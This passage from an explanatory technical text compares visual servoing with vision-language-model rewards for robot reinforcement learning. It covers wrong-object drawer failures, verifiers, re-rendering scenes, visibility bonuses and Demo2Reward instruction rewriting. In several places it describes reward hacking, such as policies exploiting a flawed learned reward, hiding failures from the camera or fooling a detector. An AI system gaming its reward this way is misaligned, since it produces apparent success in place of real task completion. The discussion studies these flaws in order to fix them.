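The controller can solve the last equation for v_z and then the other two for v_x and v_y. This works at any positive depth, so the translations have no singular configurations. Because there are six components for six camera motions, there are also no surplus measurements that could trap the camera in a local minimum. In the 180-degree example, with the chosen point at the center of the image, only the rotation term is nonzero, so the camera turns in place.

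This method needs estimates of the rotation and the ratio Z/Z*. The engineer can compute both from a homography, a matrix that maps points on a flat surface from one image to another. Four matched points are enough to find the homography, without a three-dimensional model of the object. But each homography fits two possible rotations, so the engineer must know something about the goal pose to pick the right one.

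With perfect measurements, the camera reaches the goal wherever it starts, but any error in the pose estimate carries over into the pose term. With the plate 1 m away, a few pixels of noise could give the wrong tilt estimate. The method also keeps only the chosen point on a straight path across the image, so the rest of the object can leave the frame.

A second camera supplies depth more directly. With two parallel cameras a distance b apart, the horizontal position of a point at depth Z differs between the two images by b/Z. For cameras 100 mm apart with a focal length of 600 pixels, a drawer front at 1 m shifts by 60 pixels between the images, and the same front pulled out by 54 mm shifts by 63.4 pixels. The engineer no longer needs to know the drawer's true width to tell an open drawer from a slightly wider closed one, but both cameras must see the same point and their relative position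 must be calibrated.

The most direct addition to a reward is the true state, as in the control runs on the drawer. When the state isn't available, outcome labels can supply some of the same information. Luo and colleagues fitted a success classifier, which they call a verifier, to such labels. Its inputs are image features from the policy's two cameras, averaged over the last five observations, and the change in those features since the start of the attempt.

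The drawer verifier was fitted to 384 labeled attempts, including 91 successes. Many came from policies already trained on learned rewards, so the labels could cover behavior that such training encourages. On attempts from the second drawer experiment, the verifier scored a success above a wrong-object failure 86% of the time, compared with 37% for Robometer.

Training on the product of the verifier's and Robometer's scores raised success by 15.5 percentage points, about as much as training on the verifier alone, so adding Robometer had no noticeable benefit. Neither reward measurably changed wrong-object failures. The verifier solved the wrong-object problem here, but every new task needs its own labels. Stacking took between 456 and 2,536 labels. On a real robot, people would have to label attempts by hand, and a policy might later find a mistake that none of the labeled attempts contain.

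Depth sensors, touch sensors and extra cameras could also add information to a reward. A depth sensor could show that a toy is hovering above a towel, and a force sensor in the gripper could show that it is empty. But neither would prevent the wrong-object failures in the drawer task, because the upper drawer does open and its handle resists the gripper just as the middle drawer's does. These sensors supply evidence missing from the image, but Robometer's mistake was failing to connect the word "middle" to the right drawer.

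Adding cameras doesn't always help either. Tu and colleagues got a worse progress estimate when they averaged predictions from a good camera with those from a bad one. In servoing, geometry provides a formula for combining the two views, but a VLM reward has no such formula, so the two cases correspond only partly.

### Keeping the target in view

Gans and Hutchinson proposed a controller that switches between pose-based and image-based servoing so that each limits the other's failures. It tracks how far the outermost feature point is from the image center and how far the camera is from the object. If the points get too far from the center during pose-based servoing, the controller switches to image-based servoing, which pulls them back in. If the camera retreats too far during image-based servoing, the controller switches to pose-based servoing.

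Switching can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable alone, so Gans and Hutchinson had to prove that their switching rule works. Their proof relies on the remaining rotation, which pose-based servoing reduces and image-based servoing never increases. After a finite number of switches, the remaining rotation is small enough that either method reduces both the image error and the pose error, and the camera settles at the goal.

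In a simulated 160-degree turn, the combined controller started with image-based servoing because the points were near the edge of the frame. It switched to the other method when the camera had backed away too far, and it reached the goal.

The proof assumes that there are no local minima, which switching doesn't remove, and that the goal lies within both limits. With the simplest version of the rule, which keeps all points inside a circle that fits within the image, the proof doesn't cover the earlier example of a 640 by 480 image. The circle's radius can be at most 240 pixels, but the corner's goal position is 300 pixels from the center. The controller also needs estimates of depth and pose.

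When engineers know the scene well, they can instead plan the features' path in advance so that the target stays visible and the arm avoids its joint limits. The controller then follows a goal that moves along this path, so the error stays small throughout. Image-based servoing works best when the error is small.

The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a visibility reward, a bonus for keeping an object in view. Cheng, Agarwal and Fragkiadaki tested one in *Reinforcement Learning of Active Vision for Manipulating Objects under Occlusions* (2018). Their simulated robot pushed an object to a target while controlling its own camera, and up to three obstacles could block the view. The robot lost one point for every step until the object was within 2 cm of the target. With the visibility reward, it also gained 0.25 points for every step in which a detector found the object.

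| Camera | Visibility reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned movement | No | 71.0% |
| Learned movement | Yes | 68.4% |
| Random movement | No | 55.7% |
| Fixed | No | 55.8% |

Learning to move the camera helped, but adding a bonus for keeping the object in view didn't. The 2.6-point difference is small compared with the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that the bonus did harm. Cheng and colleagues note that their training method is known to work poorly with frequent rewards. Even without the bonus, the robot also had a reason to look at the object, because it needed to see it to push it accurately.

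The size of a visibility reward matters. Here the robot still lost 0.75 points for each step with the object in view, so waiting never raised its score. If the visibility bonus had been more than one point, the robot could have earned more by watching the object than by finishing the task.

The comparison with switching is only suggestive, because a switching rule sets a limit, while a policy can give up a visibility bonus for reward elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues also computed the task reward from the object's true position, so hiding the object could never raise it. A policy trained on a VLM reward could gain by hiding a failure, and the bonus would have to outweigh that gain. The bonus would also depend on a detector that the policy might learn to fool.

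### Putting the other objects back

In the drawer task, rescoring attempts on images with the other drawers back in place removed the extra wrong-object failures. After each attempt, Luo and colleagues restored the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames and moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position. They left the arm and the middle drawer where they were, rendered the frames again, and gave them to Robometer with the original instruction. In the stacking task, they moved only the decoy cube back.

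After re-rendering, opening the upper drawer doesn't directly affect the score, just as turning the camera doesn't affect a corner's distance from the image center when the interaction matrix is written in cylindrical coordinates. The arm is still visible, though, which may be why wrong-object failures averaged 0.19 instead of zero.

On the drawer task, policies trained on the re-rendered reward did about as well as policies trained on the true drawer opening. The table also includes two controls:

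| Reward during training | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 17% | 14% |
| Robometer | 8 | 27% | 24% |
| Robometer, re-rendered with objects put back | 3 | 31% | 16% |
| Robometer, re-rendered with nothing put back | 1 | 28% | 26% |
| Robometer, but zero if an unnamed object moved | 1 | 5% | 6% |
| True drawer opening | 8 | 32% | 16% |

Rendering the scene again without putting anything back left the problem in place, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

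A seemingly simpler way to get the same effect failed badly. Luo and colleagues set the reward to zero if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, and after training, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer more than 1 mm, so the rule removed the reward for nearly all of them. A looser limit would spare more successes, but someone would have to choose it for each task. Withholding the reward whenever the arm covers the drawer could fail in the same way if successful attempts usually cover it too.

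For stacking, the researchers used the arrangement in which ordinary Robometer training had raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. The starting policy stacked the target in 24 of 128 attempts and the decoy in 26. Three runs on the re-rendered reward ended with 102 to 106 successes and no wrong-object stacks, while three runs with nothing put back ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks.

The improvement carried over to the physical robot. In 120 trials each, policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered reward had 13 wrong-object failures and 22 successes, while policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores had 29 wrong-object failures and 21 successes. The wrong-object failure rate was 13.3 percentage points lower with the re-rendered reward, plus or minus 10 points. The policies trained on that reward ran after the other trials instead of being mixed in at random, so a change in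 the setup over time could have affected the comparison.

Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator during training and a list of the objects each instruction names. That list connects "the middle drawer" to a particular drawer in the scene, a connection Robometer failed to make. On a real robot, someone would have to edit the upper drawer's movement out of the video.

The repair removes the reward for moving other objects but doesn't penalize moving them. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer still rose by 4.7 points, about the same as with the true reward. The repair also doesn't help if the reward model mistakes a hovering target cube for a stacked one, because the re-rendered images will contain the same hovering cube. And some tasks require moving objects that the instruction doesn't mention. If a robot has to lift a box to reach the cup underneath,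 putting the box back in the re-rendered image would hide the cup.

### Setting the goal from demonstrations

In servoing, recording the goal features s* at the goal pose is often more accurate than calculating them from a model of the object and camera, because recording cancels some errors. For example, if poor calibration shifts a pose estimate by 20 mm at the goal, a controller given the true goal pose will stop 20 mm away from it. If the engineer instead records the goal with the same camera and software, the recorded pose contains the same shift, and the two errors cancel.

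*From Demonstrations to Rewards* introduces Demo2Reward, which also uses recordings of success to correct for a VLM's errors. It keeps the VLM fixed and rewrites the instruction. It starts with 3 to 10 expert demonstrations, in which a person or a program has marked the frames where the task is complete. It cuts each demonstration into progressively longer clips, and the VLM judges whether each clip shows a success.

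A second VLM then proposes a better instruction, using the current wording, its error rates, one full demonstration and five clips that the first VLM misjudged. The method keeps a new wording only if it improves the score

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

The small weight makes avoiding false positives far more important than recognizing successes, so a useless instruction that rejects every clip scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. To avoid getting stuck on such an instruction, the researchers run the search ten times, with 100 rewrites each, and take the best result.

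The table shows the share of clips from three demonstrations that the VLM accepted in each of four simulated tasks:

| Task | Unfinished clips, before | Unfinished clips, after | Finished clips, before | Finished clips, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |
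| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |

The new instructions removed every false positive on these clips, but the method had used the same clips to choose the instructions. With the square nut, the VLM missed more than nine out of ten clips of the completed task, yet the policy learned better than it had with the original wording. With the stick, the VLM had never given a reward under the original wording, so the improvement came from recognizing successes.

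On four simulated benchmark tasks, policies trained with Demo2Reward outperformed those trained with every other VLM reward tested, and their success rates were up to 40% higher than with the original instruction. On one task, pushing a mug under a coffee machine, they came close to the success rate of policies trained on the true reward. Demo2Reward's new instructions also matched or beat the originals with a second training algorithm.

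The real robot started each attempt holding a lid and had to put it on a pot. The researchers optimized the instruction on ten demonstrations and ran three training runs for each reward. After about 100 attempts, success was 20% higher with Demo2Reward than with the original instruction, and about the same as with the true reward. The true reward was also a proxy, because it checked only whether the gripper was within a few centimeters of a target position, not whether the lid covered the pot.

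Some of the rewritten instructions rely on odd visual cues. One refers to a blue stick as red, and the paper suggests that such wording may match how the VLM represents the scene. Two alternative instructions for closing a box with its cover required lifting the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. Policies trained with the alternatives reached similar success rates, so these cues worked in the tested scenes. But an instruction that depends on an accidental cue could stop working when the scene changes. The paper acknowledges that the method may overfit if lighting or other visual conditions differ from those in the demonstrations.

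The comparison with recording s* is only partial, because a recorded s* specifies the value of every feature at the goal, while a few demonstrations leave the VLM's response to most other images untested. The clips show an expert's unfinished attempts, so they can help stop a VLM from rewarding a robot too early. They never show the expert opening the wrong drawer, dropping the object or blocking the camera. A VLM could therefore be given an instruction that makes it reject every unfinished clip and still accept all of those failures. The researchers didn't test Demo2Reward in a scene with two similar objects.
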